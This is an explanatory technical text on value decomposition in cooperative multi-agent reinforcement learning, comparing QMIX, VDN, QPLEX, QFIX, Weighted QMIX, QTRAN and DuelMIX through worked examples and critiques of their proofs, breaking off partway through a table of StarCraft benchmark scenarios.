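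The gap could matter because information available only during training can cause errors in execution. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), also by Amato, calls COMA's use of a state-only critic incorrect. Such a critic has no access to the agents' memories, although these affect what the agents do next. QMIX uses the state in addition to the histories, since each agent's utility still depends on its own history.

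A definition that includes the state has to handle cases like this constructed one, in which an agent can attack or wait and its teammates' actions have no effect. With probability 0.1 the enemy is exposed, and attacking earns the team 10. With probability 0.9 the enemy has set an ambush, and attacking loses 2. Waiting always earns 0, and the episode ends after either action. The training program can read which case applies, but nothing in any agent's history reveals it.

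With full information, the agent should attack in the first case and wait in the second. If it can't tell the cases apart, it has to make the same choice in both. Attacking is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 on average, so it should wait.

Hong, Jin and Tang (2022), in *Rethinking Individual Global Max in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply IGM to each state separately and prove that it can then fail. Their proof takes two states that look the same to the agents. The utilities are the same in both, so IGM would require both states to have the same best joint action. If the best joint actions differ, as with the exposed enemy and the ambush, no utilities can satisfy IGM. Hong and colleagues call such a decomposition lossy. But the loss comes from what the agents can't see, so any other method in which they act on the same histories would have it too.

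Marchesini and colleagues instead average over the states that are possible given the joint history:

$$\prod_{a=1}^{n} \arg\max_{u^a} Q_a(\tau^a,u^a) \;=\; \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\mid\boldsymbol{\tau}}\big[\,Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau},\mathbf{u},s)\,\big]$$

Baisero and colleagues call this property stateful IGM. In the example, the true values average −0.8 for attacking and 0 for waiting, so utilities that rank waiting first satisfy it. The utilities must identify the best action given the histories, rather than the best action in each state.

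### The same joint action in every state

QMIX satisfies stateful IGM because the state can't change which joint action has the highest team value. The proof by Marchesini and colleagues has two steps. First, the hypernetworks output non-negative weights for every state, so the one-agent-at-a-time argument applies in each state separately. The utilities don't depend on the state, so the argument always leads to the same joint action $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$:

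$$Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau},\hat{\mathbf{u}},s) \;\ge\; Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau},\mathbf{u},s) \qquad \text{for every state } s \text{ and joint action } \mathbf{u}$$

Second, averaging preserves the inequality. If $p(s)$ is the probability of each state, multiplying both sides by $p(s)$ and adding them up gives

$$\sum_s p(s)\,Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau},\hat{\mathbf{u}},s) \;\ge\; \sum_s p(s)\,Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau},\mathbf{u},s)$$

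This is true for any probabilities, including those of the states given the joint history, so the training program never has to work out how likely each state is.

For example, suppose an agent's utilities are 3 for advancing and 1 for staying. In one state the mixer has a weight of 2 and a bias of 0, so the team values are 6 and 2. In another it has a weight of 0.5 and a bias of −4, so the team values are −2.5 and −3.5. The values differ greatly between the states, but advancing has the higher value in both and therefore in any average over them. The constraint rules out a weight such as −1 in the second state, which could reverse the order.

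Averaging over states also removes some of the ties caused by zero weights. If an agent's weight is zero in one state but positive in another that is possible given the same histories, its best action has a strictly higher average value than its other actions.

The result also affects the training targets. In the ambush example, a team value with a different best action in each state would pass back 10 when the enemy is exposed and 0 when it isn't. That averages 1, but agents that act only on their own histories can average at most 0. QMIX's target uses the same action in both states, so it evaluates a choice the agents can make.

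The state therefore affects what the utilities learn, by scaling and shifting the errors that train them, but not which action a given set of utilities selects. Marchesini and colleagues also suggest that training may not use the state's information at all, because the definition of stateful IGM averages over the state. This doesn't follow from the proof, because training computes an error for each sampled state with that state's own weights. In experiments, they replaced the state with random noise or zeros, which tests the suggestion more directly.

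### Consistent choices can still be wrong

Marchesini and colleagues report that using the state adds no "state-induced bias" compared with a version of QMIX that doesn't use it, though the mixer's own restrictions remain a source of bias. Their proof covers only agreement between the utilities and the team value. It doesn't show that training with the state produces the same ranking of actions as training without it, or an equally good one.

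The ambush example shows how the two can differ. The table assumes that training data contain attacking and waiting equally often, and that the mixer can have any non-negative weight and any bias in each of the two states. It gives the best-fitting predictions for a sum without the state, a sum with a state-dependent bias, and a mixer with state-dependent weights and biases. The mixer appears twice because its best fit depends on which action has the higher utility.

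| State and action | Reward | Sum without the state | Sum plus state-dependent bias | Mixer, attacking ranked first | Mixer, waiting ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, attack | 10 | −0.8 | 4.6 | 10 | 5 |
| Exposed, wait | 0 | 0 | 5.4 | 0 | 5 |
| Ambush, attack | −2 | −0.8 | −1.4 | −1 | −2 |
| Ambush, wait | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | −1 | 0 |
| **Mean squared error** | | **6.48** | **3.24** | **0.9** | **2.5** |

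Without the state, the fit gives attacking its true average of −0.8, so the agent learns to wait. A state-dependent bias halves the error but leaves the gap between the two actions at −0.8, so the agent still waits.

The mixer has the lowest error when the utilities rank attacking first. It then fits the values for the exposed enemy exactly, for instance with utilities of 1 and 0, a weight of 10 and no bias. In the ambush it can't predict less for attacking than for waiting, so its best fit is −1 for both, with a weight of 0 and a bias of −1. Both predictions are off by 1, and the ambush has probability 0.9, so the mean squared error is 0.9.

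If the utilities rank waiting first, the mixer fits the ambush exactly but has to predict 5 for both actions against the exposed enemy. Each prediction is off by 5 in a state with probability 0.1, so the expected squared error is 2.5. Minimising the error therefore favours attacking, which loses 0.8 per episode on average. The zero weight also prevents losses in the ambush from changing the agent's utilities.

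This solution satisfies stateful IGM. The mixer's average prediction is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 for attacking and −0.9 for waiting. The team value and the utilities both incorrectly rank attacking above waiting.

The mistake arises because the mixer compares mean squared stakes instead of mean stakes. Let $g(s)$ be the true value of attacking minus that of waiting in state $s$. Where the chosen ranking is wrong for a state, the best prediction is halfway between the two values, with a squared error of $g(s)^2/4$. The two rankings therefore have errors of

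$$E_{\text{attack first}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{s:\,g(s)<0} p(s)\,g(s)^2, \qquad E_{\text{wait first}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{s:\,g(s)>0} p(s)\,g(s)^2$$

The expected gain from attacking is 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the expected loss is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so waiting is correct. The mixer instead compares 0.1 × 10² = 10 with 0.9 × 2² = 3.6, so it favours attacking. Squaring gives too much importance to rare outcomes with high stakes. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting would be correct for any ambush loss above about 1.1, but the mixer would favour it only above about 3.3. The same error can also make an agent too cautious. If attacking gained 2 with probability 0.9 and lost 10 with probability 0.1, it would be worth 0.8 on average, but the mixer would still favour waiting.

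More exploration wouldn't fix this. The agent can't tell the two states apart, so it attacks equally often in both. Changing how often it attacks multiplies the errors of both rankings by the same factor, so the same ranking still has the smaller error.

Several things could prevent the mistake in practice. Training may settle on the waiting solution even though its error is higher. That solution fits the ambush exactly and has zero weight against the exposed enemy, so training on either state doesn't move the utilities towards attacking. Real hypernetworks also share parameters across states, so they can't set each state's weights freely. And an agent may be able to scout first, so that its history reveals the ambush. The example shows that a better fit can come with a worse policy, but not how often this happens in StarCraft.

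The example depends on partial observability. In *Weighted QMIX*, Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) analyse an idealised QMIX in which every agent sees the full state and has separate utilities for each state. They note that improving the fit in one state then doesn't worsen it in another. When two states look the same to an agent, it must rank its actions the same way in both, and the squared error determines which state has more influence on that ranking.

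### How the error affects earlier steps

In longer tasks, a wrong ranking also distorts the targets for earlier moves. For example, an agent might decide to approach the enemy one step before choosing between attacking and waiting, with $\gamma$ = 0.9 and no reward for approaching. The mixer's predictions give approaching an average target of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so it looks slightly worthwhile. If the agent then attacks, the true value of approaching is 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.72, an average loss.

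Hong and colleagues describe this process generally by dividing the error at each step into a part from the lossy decomposition and a part from everything else. They show that the total error at time $t$ is the sum of all later errors, with an error $k$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^k$. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the errors are equal and have the same sign, the total can approach 100 times the error of a single step. Errors of opposite signs can cancel, though, so the errors passed back to earlier steps do not necessarily grow.

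Their remedy handles the two problems separately. They first train expert agents whose utilities depend on the full state, so that hidden information can't cause errors in the targets. Other agents, which see only local observations, then learn to imitate the experts' actions. Hong and colleagues tested this in six StarCraft scenarios in which each unit knew only its own attributes and available actions. QMIX's average win rate was 47.8% alone and 68.9% with imitation. The gain was largest in a scenario with three units against five, where the win rate rose from 1.9% to 43.9%.

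These results fit the theory that errors accumulate, but they don't separate that effect from other possible causes. The experts also had an easier problem to learn, and copying an action is different from learning its value. The improvement was smaller when the units could see further.

The mixer gives the largest stakes too much importance, whereas imitation can go wrong by ignoring the stakes. Hong and colleagues show that the best imitator scores an action by the share of matching states in which the expert would choose it. In the ambush example, the expert waits in 90% of cases, so the imitator correctly waits. If the enemy were exposed 30% of the time, attacking would be worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6 on average, but the imitator would still wait because the expert would wait in the other 70% of cases.

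### QPLEX, Weighted QMIX and later theory

The consistency proof also works for QPLEX, which can represent some team values that QMIX can't. QPLEX splits each agent's utility into the utility of its best action and an advantage, which is the chosen action's utility minus the best action's. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. QPLEX then sums the advantages, each multiplied by a strictly positive weight that may depend on the state and the joint action. In every state, this sum is zero when all agents take a best action and negative otherwise. Marchesini and colleagues conclude that the best joint action is again the same in every state, so averaging can't change it.

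However, relying on the state limits what QPLEX can represent. In theory, it can represent every team value that satisfies IGM if its weights and biases depend on the joint history. The usual code gives them only the state, and Marchesini and colleagues show that QPLEX then loses this ability. For a given state, the part of the team value that doesn't depend on the chosen actions is a sum of one term per agent. This sum can't represent a team that does well only if two agents remember the same signal, because neither agent's history alone reveals whether the memories match.

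Weighted QMIX is harder to analyse. It gives less weight to errors on joint actions that seem worse, and takes its targets from a second network that has no monotonicity constraint. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues prove that an idealised version converges to the optimal policy, but the proof assumes that every agent sees the full state, which isn't true in the tasks where they run their deep-learning version. Marchesini and colleagues knew of no extension of the proof to partial observability, and report that their own method for QMIX and QPLEX doesn't carry over to Weighted QMIX.

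The structure of Weighted QMIX suggests why. Its agents still choose actions through a monotonic mixer, so their choice is the same in every state. But the convergence proof also requires this choice to maximize the unconstrained network's value, and the joint action that does so can change with the state. The one-agent-at-a-time argument doesn't apply to that network.

The ambush example shows that the original guarantee can fail. Let the second network know the true values, and let errors on the worse action in each state count for only a fraction $\alpha$ as much as errors on the better one. If the ranking is wrong for a state, the smallest possible weighted error is proportional to

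$$\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\;g(s)^2$$

The factor in front is the same for the exposed enemy and the ambush, so the comparison is still 10 against 3.6, which favours attacking. With full observability, the weighting recovers the best action for every state. Here no weighting of this form can help, because it changes the importance of actions within each state but not the relative importance of the two states.

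Later work has studied what a mixer should receive as input. Baisero and colleagues analyse QFIX, a family of methods that adds a small network to VDN or QMIX to let it represent more team values. If the added network receives both the joint history and the state, QFIX satisfies stateful IGM and can represent a version of the full IGM class. If it receives only the state, the conclusions are the same as for QPLEX. Baisero and colleagues add that versions using the state often perform well in practice. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* treats which extra information to use, and how, as an open question.

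*Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) examines whether the constraint is necessary. It models the training of an unconstrained mixer as a continuous process in which the agents mostly take their highest-utility actions. In this model, solutions that violate IGM are unstable, so small disturbances push training away from them, while solutions that satisfy it are stable. The formal analysis covers only a single state, and hidden states create a further difficulty. In the ambush example, a mixer with weights of either sign could fit both states exactly whichever action the utilities ranked first, so minimizing prediction error alone would not lead the agent to prefer waiting over attacking.

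## Team values that monotonic mixing cannot represent

With QMIX's monotonic mixing, the state can change how much an agent's action matters but not how the agent ranks its actions. Monotonic mixing also prevents an agent's best action from depending on what a teammate does at the same moment. Many cooperative tasks have this dependence. For example, attacking a strong enemy may help only if a teammate attacks too.

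### From sums to all consistent team values

The four games in the table distinguish three classes of team value. In each game, two agents each choose A or B once, and the team receives the listed reward. The last three columns show whether a sum of utilities, a monotonic mixer, or any team value that satisfies IGM can represent the rewards.

| Both choose A | Only one chooses B | Both choose B | Sum fits? | Monotonic mixer fits? | IGM possible? |
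|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | No | No | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | No | No | No |

If the team's reward is 0, 1 or 2 when zero, one or two agents choose B, each choice of B adds 1, so a sum of per-agent values fits exactly. A monotonic mixer can fit the earlier game with rewards of 0, 1 and 8, but a sum can't. The best sum gives −1.5, 2.5 and 6.5, which is off by 1.5 for every joint action.

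Suppose the team value is 2 if both agents choose A, 1 if they choose differently, and 8 if both choose B. Switching from A to B then loses 1 if the teammate chooses A and gains 7 if the teammate chooses B. No monotonic mixer can represent these values, because it would need each agent to rank the two actions the same way whatever the teammate chooses. IGM can still hold, because both agents can rank B first and the best joint action is for both to choose B. IGM can likewise hold in any one-step game with a single best joint action.

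The game with 1, 0 and 1 has two best joint actions. If each agent ranks A and B equally, the combinations of their best actions include one agent choosing A and the other B, which earns 0. If both agents prefer A, the only combination is both choosing A, which leaves out the equally good option of both choosing B. The strict definition of IGM therefore fails in both cases. The second case satisfies the weaker definition from the previous section, which only requires the agents to find one best joint action.

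QMIX can find the best joint action and its exact value without representing a game's whole reward table. Rashid and colleagues show this with the game whose rewards are 2, 1 and 8, where the best monotonic fit predicts 8 when both agents choose B and 4/3 for everything else. In the *Weighted QMIX* paper, they prove more generally that if the best monotonic fit ranks the best joint action first, it gives that action its exact value.

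The errors then fall on the other joint actions, which affects credit. If the teammate chooses A, an agent that switches from A to B lowers the team's payoff by 1, and a difference reward would reflect this loss. The monotonic fit predicts 4/3 both before and after the switch, so it shows no loss.

### Errors that reach an earlier decision

A team value can rank the actions correctly at one step and still cause a mistake at the step before. Rashid and colleagues built a two-step game to isolate this effect. At the first step, agent 1 chooses between two branches and agent 2's action has no effect. At the second step, one branch gives a reward of 7 whatever the agents do, and the other is the game with rewards of 0, 1 and 8. The best plan is for agent 1 to choose the branch with that game and for both agents to then choose B.

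VDN and QMIX trained for 5,000 episodes with entirely random actions, so that both would see every joint action. The table shows the learned values. The first-step values are averaged over agent 2's action, which has no effect at that step.

| | First step: branch worth 7 | First step: branch worth up to 8 | Second branch: both choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 6.94 | about 6.36 | 6.51 |
| QMIX | 6.93 | 7.92 | 8.00 |

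In the second branch, VDN correctly ranks action B first for both agents, but it values the best outcome at 6.51 instead of 8. Q-learning passes this maximum back to the first step, so VDN values the branch below the other one, which guarantees 7. VDN therefore chooses the branch worth 7, while QMIX chooses the one worth 8. QMIX's first-step values match 7 and 8 after discounting by 0.99.

The experiment supports the claim that QMIX can represent more team values than VDN. It doesn't test the claim about extra information, because VDN's agents can already tell the branches apart. If they couldn't, VDN's values would be the same in both branches.

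Rashid and colleagues then compared the maximum values that QMIX and VDN learned on random one-step games with two to four agents and two to four actions per agent. One joint action always gave a reward of 10, and they drew the other rewards uniformly between 0 and 10. The agents again explored at random. Over ten runs per setting, QMIX's median maximum was much closer to 10 than VDN's.

Sums have trouble here because they are built from averages, which a single joint action barely affects when there are many joint actions. With two agents and two actions each, the best additive fit gives the best joint action an average value of 8.75. With four agents and four actions each, that joint action is one of 256, and the average is only about 5.25. VDN's maximum can be higher than these values if it predicts a larger value for another joint action. The experiment measured only the maximum, so it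 doesn't show how often either method chose the right joint action.

### A game in which QMIX settles on the wrong action

A three-action game is harder for QMIX. The rows are agent 1's actions and the columns are agent 2's.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 12 | −12 | −12 |
| **B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best joint action is for both agents to choose A, but A is the worst choice if the teammate chooses anything else. If the teammate chooses A with probability $q$, choosing A earns $24q - 12$ on average and choosing B or C earns $-12q$. A is better only if $q$ exceeds one third, which is how often a teammate acting uniformly at random chooses it. Once both agents choose A slightly less often than that, each earns more on average by avoiding it. This problem is known as relative overgeneralisation.

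*Beyond Monotonicity* reports that QMIX, trained on this game with mostly greedy exploration, learned utilities of about −5 for A and 0.1 for B and C. It predicted −12.0 for every joint action that included A and about 0 for the rest, so the agents earned 0 instead of 12. In a second game, the best reward was 12, but QMIX settled on a safer alternative worth 10.

Exploration explains why the prediction for the best joint action can be so far off. Suppose that both agents prefer B and take a random action 5% of the time. Each then chooses A once in 60 steps on average, and both choose A together only once in 3,600. With A ranked last, the mixer can't predict a higher value when both agents choose A than when only one does. Its best prediction for all these cases is their average payoff, which is about −11.8 because the payoff of 12 is so rare.

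If training sampled all nine joint actions equally, a monotonic team value that ranks A first could fit this game better than one that ranks A last. The best fit with A first would predict 12 for the best joint action and −6 for the other eight, with a total squared error of 288. The best fit with A last would have an error of 460.8. QMIX therefore fails in this game because of how it gathers data and learns.

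This distinction matters for a similar example in *Weighted QMIX*, where the best reward is 8 instead of 12. The paper claims that the best monotonic fit ranks A last. The fit it presents predicts −12 for the best joint action and is exact elsewhere, so its squared error is $20^2 = 400$. Predicting 8 for the best joint action and −6 elsewhere ranks A first and has an error of only 288, so the example doesn't support the claim. The claim is correct for some other games. If the best reward is 6, ranking A last gives an error of 259.2, against 288 for ranking it first. In that game, even perfect optimisation with equal data on every joint action would lead to the wrong choice.

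### Changing which errors matter

Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic mixer but changes the errors it minimises. In the idealised version, every agent sees the state, and the mixer fits a second, unrestricted estimate $\hat{Q}^*$ by minimising

$$\sum_{\mathbf{u}} w(s,\mathbf{u})\,\big(\hat{Q}^*(s,\mathbf{u}) - Q_{tot}(s,\mathbf{u})\big)^2$$

One version, central weighting, sets $w = 1$ for the best joint action and a smaller number $\alpha$ for all others. The other, optimistic weighting, sets $w = 1$ for any joint action whose value the mixer underestimates, since that action could be the best one, and $w = \alpha$ for the rest.

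In the game with a best reward of 6, central weighting with $\alpha = 0.5$ reverses the comparison. The error from ranking A first falls from 288 to 144, because this ranking predicts the best joint action exactly and all its errors are on the other joint actions, which now count half. Ranking A last has an error of 216, because its error on the best joint action still counts in full.

Rashid and colleagues prove that some positive $\alpha$ recovers the best joint action under either weighting. Their proof uses an $\alpha$ smaller than

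$$\frac{\Delta^2 (1-\gamma)^2}{R^2\,K^n}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and second-best values, $R$ is the range of rewards, and $K^n$ is the number of joint actions. With eight agents, ten actions each, a gap of 1, a reward range of 10 and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is $10^{-14}$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the experiments used values between 0.1 and 0.75. Performance dropped considerably when $\alpha$ was too low, so the proof gives little guidance on which value to choose.

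In the practical algorithm both estimates learn from the target

$$y = r + \gamma\,\hat{Q}^*(s',\boldsymbol{\tau}',\hat{\mathbf{u}}')$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{u}}'$ contains each agent's highest-utility action. The monotonic mixer proposes a joint action and the unrestricted network values it, which avoids a search over all joint actions. The unrestricted network can take the state as an ordinary input beside the utilities. On one StarCraft map where this design did badly, replacing its first layer with weights from a hypernetwork improved results substantially. The replacement also added an attention-like softmax, so the improvement may not come from the hypernetwork alone.

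QTRAN, which Son and colleagues introduced in 2019, also learns an unrestricted estimate $\hat{Q}$, but combines it with a plain sum of utilities. Let $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ contain each agent's highest-utility action. As Rashid and colleagues describe the method, the sum should satisfy

$$\sum_a Q_a(\hat{u}^a) = \hat{Q}(\hat{\mathbf{u}}), \qquad \sum_a Q_a(u^a) \ge \hat{Q}(\mathbf{u}) \;\text{ for every other } \mathbf{u}$$

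These conditions guarantee that $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ is the best joint action under $\hat{Q}$. Any other joint action has a value no greater than its sum of utilities, and no sum exceeds the one for $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$. In the three-action game, utilities of 6 for A and 0 for B and C satisfy the conditions. The sums are 12, 6 and 0 where the rewards are 12, −12 and 0. QTRAN's learned utilities in *Beyond Monotonicity* were close to these values, at 6.0 and 6.3 for A and between 0.1 and 0.7 for the other actions.

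Enforcing the conditions exactly would require checking every joint action, so QTRAN penalizes violations on sampled ones instead. Rashid and colleagues show that this amounts to another choice of weights, with one for $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$, another for joint actions whose sum is too low, and zero for those whose sum is too high. The zero weight leaves overestimates of bad joint actions unpenalized, but it also discards the information in those errors. QTRAN has proved hard to train on complex tasks.

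A predator-prey task tests these remedies over many steps. Eight agents with limited sight hunt prey, and a capture requires two of them. If only one agent attempts a capture, the team receives a reward of −2. An attempt can therefore lower the team's reward on average, even though a joint capture is the goal. If a capture earned 10, for example, an attempt would raise the average reward only if a teammate joined more than one time in six.

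QMIX never learned a policy with a positive test reward. Both versions of Weighted QMIX solved the task faster than QTRAN. QMIX still failed when Rashid and colleagues added only one part of Weighted QMIX, either the unrestricted network or the weights. QPLEX can in theory represent every team value that satisfies IGM, but it failed too, so being able to represent a good solution evidently doesn't ensure that training finds it.

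### Multiplying advantages by positive weights

QPLEX, as described earlier, splits each agent's utility into its best value $V_a = \max_{u} Q_a(\tau^a,u)$ and the advantage $A_a = Q_a - V_a$. As Baisero and colleagues write it, the team value is

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_a \big[w_a(\boldsymbol{\tau})\,V_a + b_a(\boldsymbol{\tau})\big] + \sum_a \lambda_a(\boldsymbol{\tau},\mathbf{u})\,w_a(\boldsymbol{\tau})\,A_a$$

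The weights $w_a$ and $\lambda_a$ are positive, and the biases $b_a$ are unrestricted. Because $\lambda_a$ depends on the whole joint action, how much one agent's action lowers the team value can change with its teammates' actions. A monotonic mixer allows this only to a limited extent.

Baisero and colleagues argue that most of this structure is unnecessary. QFIX takes an existing method that satisfies IGM, such as VDN or QMIX, and changes its team value to

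$$Q_{\text{FIX}}(\boldsymbol{\tau},\mathbf{u}) = w(\boldsymbol{\tau},\mathbf{u})\,A_{\text{base}}(\boldsymbol{\tau},\mathbf{u}) + b(\boldsymbol{\tau}), \qquad w > 0$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the existing method's value for the joint action minus its value for the best joint action. When every agent takes its best action, the first term is zero and the team value is $b$. Any other joint action makes the first term negative. The agents' best actions therefore always maximise the team value, whatever the weight and bias are.

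QFIX can also represent every team value that satisfies IGM. For any such target, $b$ can be set to the target's maximum and $w$ to the target's advantage divided by $A_{\text{base}}$. Both advantages are negative away from the maximum, so $w$ is positive there, as required.

In the three-action game, for example, suppose VDN is the base and each agent's utility is 1 for A and 0 for B or C. The base advantage is then 0 if both choose A, −1 if one departs from A, and −2 if both do. With a bias of 12, a weight of 24 for a single departure gives 12 − 24 = −12, and a weight of 6 for a double departure gives 12 − 12 = 0. These values match the payoffs exactly, even though a single departure lowers the payoff more than a double one, an ordering that no monotonic mixer could represent.

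QPLEX found the best joint action in both games in *Beyond Monotonicity*, with learned values of 12.0 and 12.1, but its predictions for other joint actions were far off. In the first game it predicted about −44 for joint actions worth 0, and in the second about −790 for one worth 10. The paper attributes this failure to QPLEX's constraints, but the construction above shows that the correct tables lie within the full IGM class. A more likely explanation is that exploration was mostly greedy and so provided few samples of the other joint actions.

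The version of QFIX that performed best in practice adds to the base method instead of replacing its value:

$$Q_{+\text{FIX}} = Q_{\text{base}} + w\,A_{\text{base}} + b, \qquad w > -1$$

During training it also blocks the gradient through the advantage in the second term, as QPLEX's code does. Baisero and colleagues found that this helps significantly but don't fully understand why. They suggest that extreme weights would otherwise distort the agents' learning signals.

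When the gradient is blocked, the TD error can reach the utilities only through $Q_{\text{base}}$. If the base is VDN, every agent receives the same error at each step, however much $w$ depends on the state. The weight still changes the predictions, and so the size of the shared error. A good result for this version would therefore be evidence that a more expressive team value helps, not that state-dependent weights divide credit among agents.

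### Why seeing only the state loses completeness

The construction for QFIX needs a weight and a bias that depend on all the agents' histories. In the StarCraft experiments of Baisero and colleagues, as in the usual code for QPLEX, the weight and bias depend on the state instead. Baisero and colleagues say they can't prove that state-only QFIX is complete, and a constructed example shows that its basic form is not.

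Suppose a prize lies behind the left door with probability 0.6 and behind the right door otherwise. One agent must choose a door, and the team earns 10 if the agent chooses correctly. In some episodes the agent saw earlier where the prize went. In others it saw nothing and should choose left. The current state contains the prize's location but no record of what the agent saw.

After seeing the prize go behind either door, the agent can expect 10. To represent this, $b$ must be 10 in both states. If the agent sees nothing, QFIX's average value for the best action is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10, although the true value is 6. The weight can't correct this because it multiplies an advantage of zero. A bias that took the history as input could output 6.

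The additive form avoids this failure because $Q_{\text{base}}$ contains the agent's own estimate, which can be lower when the agent has seen nothing. But with VDN as the base, the value of the best joint action is a sum of one term per agent plus a term for the state. QPLEX with state-only weights has a similar sum. Neither can express a value that depends on how two agents' histories combine, as the matching-memories example in the previous section showed.

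Giving the weight and bias both the history and the state restores completeness for the team value averaged over the possible states. Baisero and colleagues prove this with a construction that ignores the state, so the proof gives no reason to expect the state to help.

### DuelMIX and the Box Pushing task

DuelMIX, which Marchesini and colleagues introduced, tries to restore the missing history in the part of the team value that doesn't depend on the chosen actions. Each agent's network learns $V_a$ and $A_a$ as separate outputs, whereas QPLEX calculates both from one set of utilities. A layer like QPLEX's then rescales them using the state. Writing $\tilde{V}_a$ and $\tilde{A}_a$ for the rescaled values, DuelMIX computes

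$$Q_{tot} = \sum_a w'_a(\boldsymbol{\tau},s)\,\tilde{V}_a + \sum_a \lambda_a(s,\mathbf{u})\,\tilde{A}_a$$

The weights $w'_a$ can have either sign because the first sum is the same for every joint action. A network computes them from the state and all the $\tilde{V}_a$, so one agent's history can affect the weight on another agent's value.

Marchesini and colleagues state that DuelMIX can represent every team value that satisfies the state-based form of IGM. This is doubtful because the weights in the second sum still depend only on the state and the actions. If one agent departs from its best action while the others keep to theirs, only that agent's advantage is nonzero, so in a given state the drop in team value can't depend on what a teammate remembers. The first sum can't add this dependence because it doesn't change with the actions. The objection that Marchesini and colleagues raise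 to state-only QPLEX seems to apply to DuelMIX's second sum too.

One test of DuelMIX was Box Pushing, in which two agents move around a 30-by-30 grid and each sees only the cell in front of it. Pushing the large box to the goal earns 100, but moving it takes both agents. One agent can push a small box to the goal for 10. An episode ends when any box reaches the goal, or after 100 steps. The team loses 10 if an agent hits the boundary or pushes the large box alone, so, as in predator-prey, a failed attempt at cooperation leaves the team worse off than no attempt.

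Over ten runs per method, DuelMIX earned more reward than the earlier methods that use the state, including QMIX and QPLEX. With those methods, the agents wandered for a few steps before one pushed a small box to the goal, while with DuelMIX both agents went straight to the small boxes and pushed them to the goal at the same time. This is more efficient, but neither agent needs the other to move a small box, so it isn't the cooperation the task was designed to require. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether a more expressive team value solves the problem of the large box.

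### Removing the constraint

The remedies so far all choose actions using utilities, and they rely on a special structure to keep those utilities consistent with a team value. *Beyond Monotonicity* examines whether QMIX could learn this consistency if its mixing weights could also be negative.

Its first theorem concerns uniformly random exploration in a one-step game. In this setting, an unconstrained mixer can fit every reward exactly even when the agents' utilities rank the actions wrongly. In the game with rewards of 0, 1 and 8, each agent could have a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B, and the mixer could predict 0 when both utilities are 1 and 8 when both are 0. Every prediction would be correct, but each agent would choose A and the team would earn 0. Nothing in training favors a consistent solution over this one.

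The paper argues that mostly greedy exploration changes this. It models exploration with a softmax, in which an agent chooses an action with probability proportional to $e^{Q_a/T}$ and a low temperature $T$ makes the best action dominate. The loss becomes

$$L = \sum_{\mathbf{u}} \mu(\mathbf{u})\,\big(y(\mathbf{u}) - Q_{tot}(\mathbf{u})\big)^2$$

where $y(\mathbf{u})$ is the true reward and $\mu(\mathbf{u})$ is the probability of each joint action, which now depends on the utilities. The second and third theorems are the stability results from the previous section. The third rests on the argument that, at an exact solution with the wrong ranking, the loss curves downwards in a direction that corrects the ranking.

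The third theorem can't be right as stated. The loss is a weighted sum of squares with positive weights, so its minimum is zero. An exact solution reaches that minimum, so the loss can't curve downwards there. In the example with reversed utilities, every TD error is zero whichever joint actions the agents explore, so training doesn't change the utilities. Greedy exploration might still steer training towards the right ranking before the fit becomes exact, but the proof doesn't establish this.

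The results on small games are more encouraging. With mostly greedy exploration, the unconstrained mixer recovered every reward in both three-action games and ranked the best joint action first. In the game with payoffs of 12, −12 and 0, the two agents' utilities were 8.1 and 7.4 for action A and about −4 for the other actions. These games last one step, so the result doesn't depend on how the method estimates later rewards.

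In longer tasks, removing the constraint creates a practical problem. The agents' separately best actions may no longer maximise the team value, so QMIX's shortcut for computing the target is unreliable. The paper replaces the maximum with the value of the joint action that the agents actually took next:

$$y = r + \gamma\,Q_{tot}(s',\mathbf{u}')$$

This target is modeled on SARSA, an older learning rule. The method averages versions of the target that use different numbers of future steps. It also adds a reward for visiting unfamiliar states, with unfamiliarity measured by one network's error in predicting the output of another network that has fixed random weights.

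The complete method outperformed QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three StarCraft battles and three football tasks, with five runs each. The battles included three units against five and six against 24. The method brought no gain on two other StarCraft battles. With five marines against six, it learned more slowly than QMIX but ended at a similar level, and in a larger battle with a healer it was slightly slower throughout.

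Removing the constraint alone gave very poor results in a battle of eight units against nine, and the paper concludes that monotonicity is useful in most cases despite its limits. Adding either the new targets or the exploration reward to ordinary QMIX did not consistently improve it. The gains therefore seem to depend on combining an unconstrained mixer with changes that make it trainable.

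## What the StarCraft benchmarks test

Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, turned small battles in StarCraft II into a standard benchmark, SMAC. A team's win rate on SMAC depends on its learning method, but also on how predictable the battles are, what the agents are rewarded for and how many battles the researchers run.

### Fourteen battles

SMAC has 14 scenarios, with teams of 2 to 27 units. A separate agent controls each allied unit.

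| Scenario | Allies | Enemies | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 2 Stalkers | 1 Spine Crawler | Easy |
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | the same | Easy |
| 3s5z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | Easy |
| 1c3s5z | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | Easy |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 Marines | 11 Marines | Easy |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 Colossi | 64 Zerglings | Hard |
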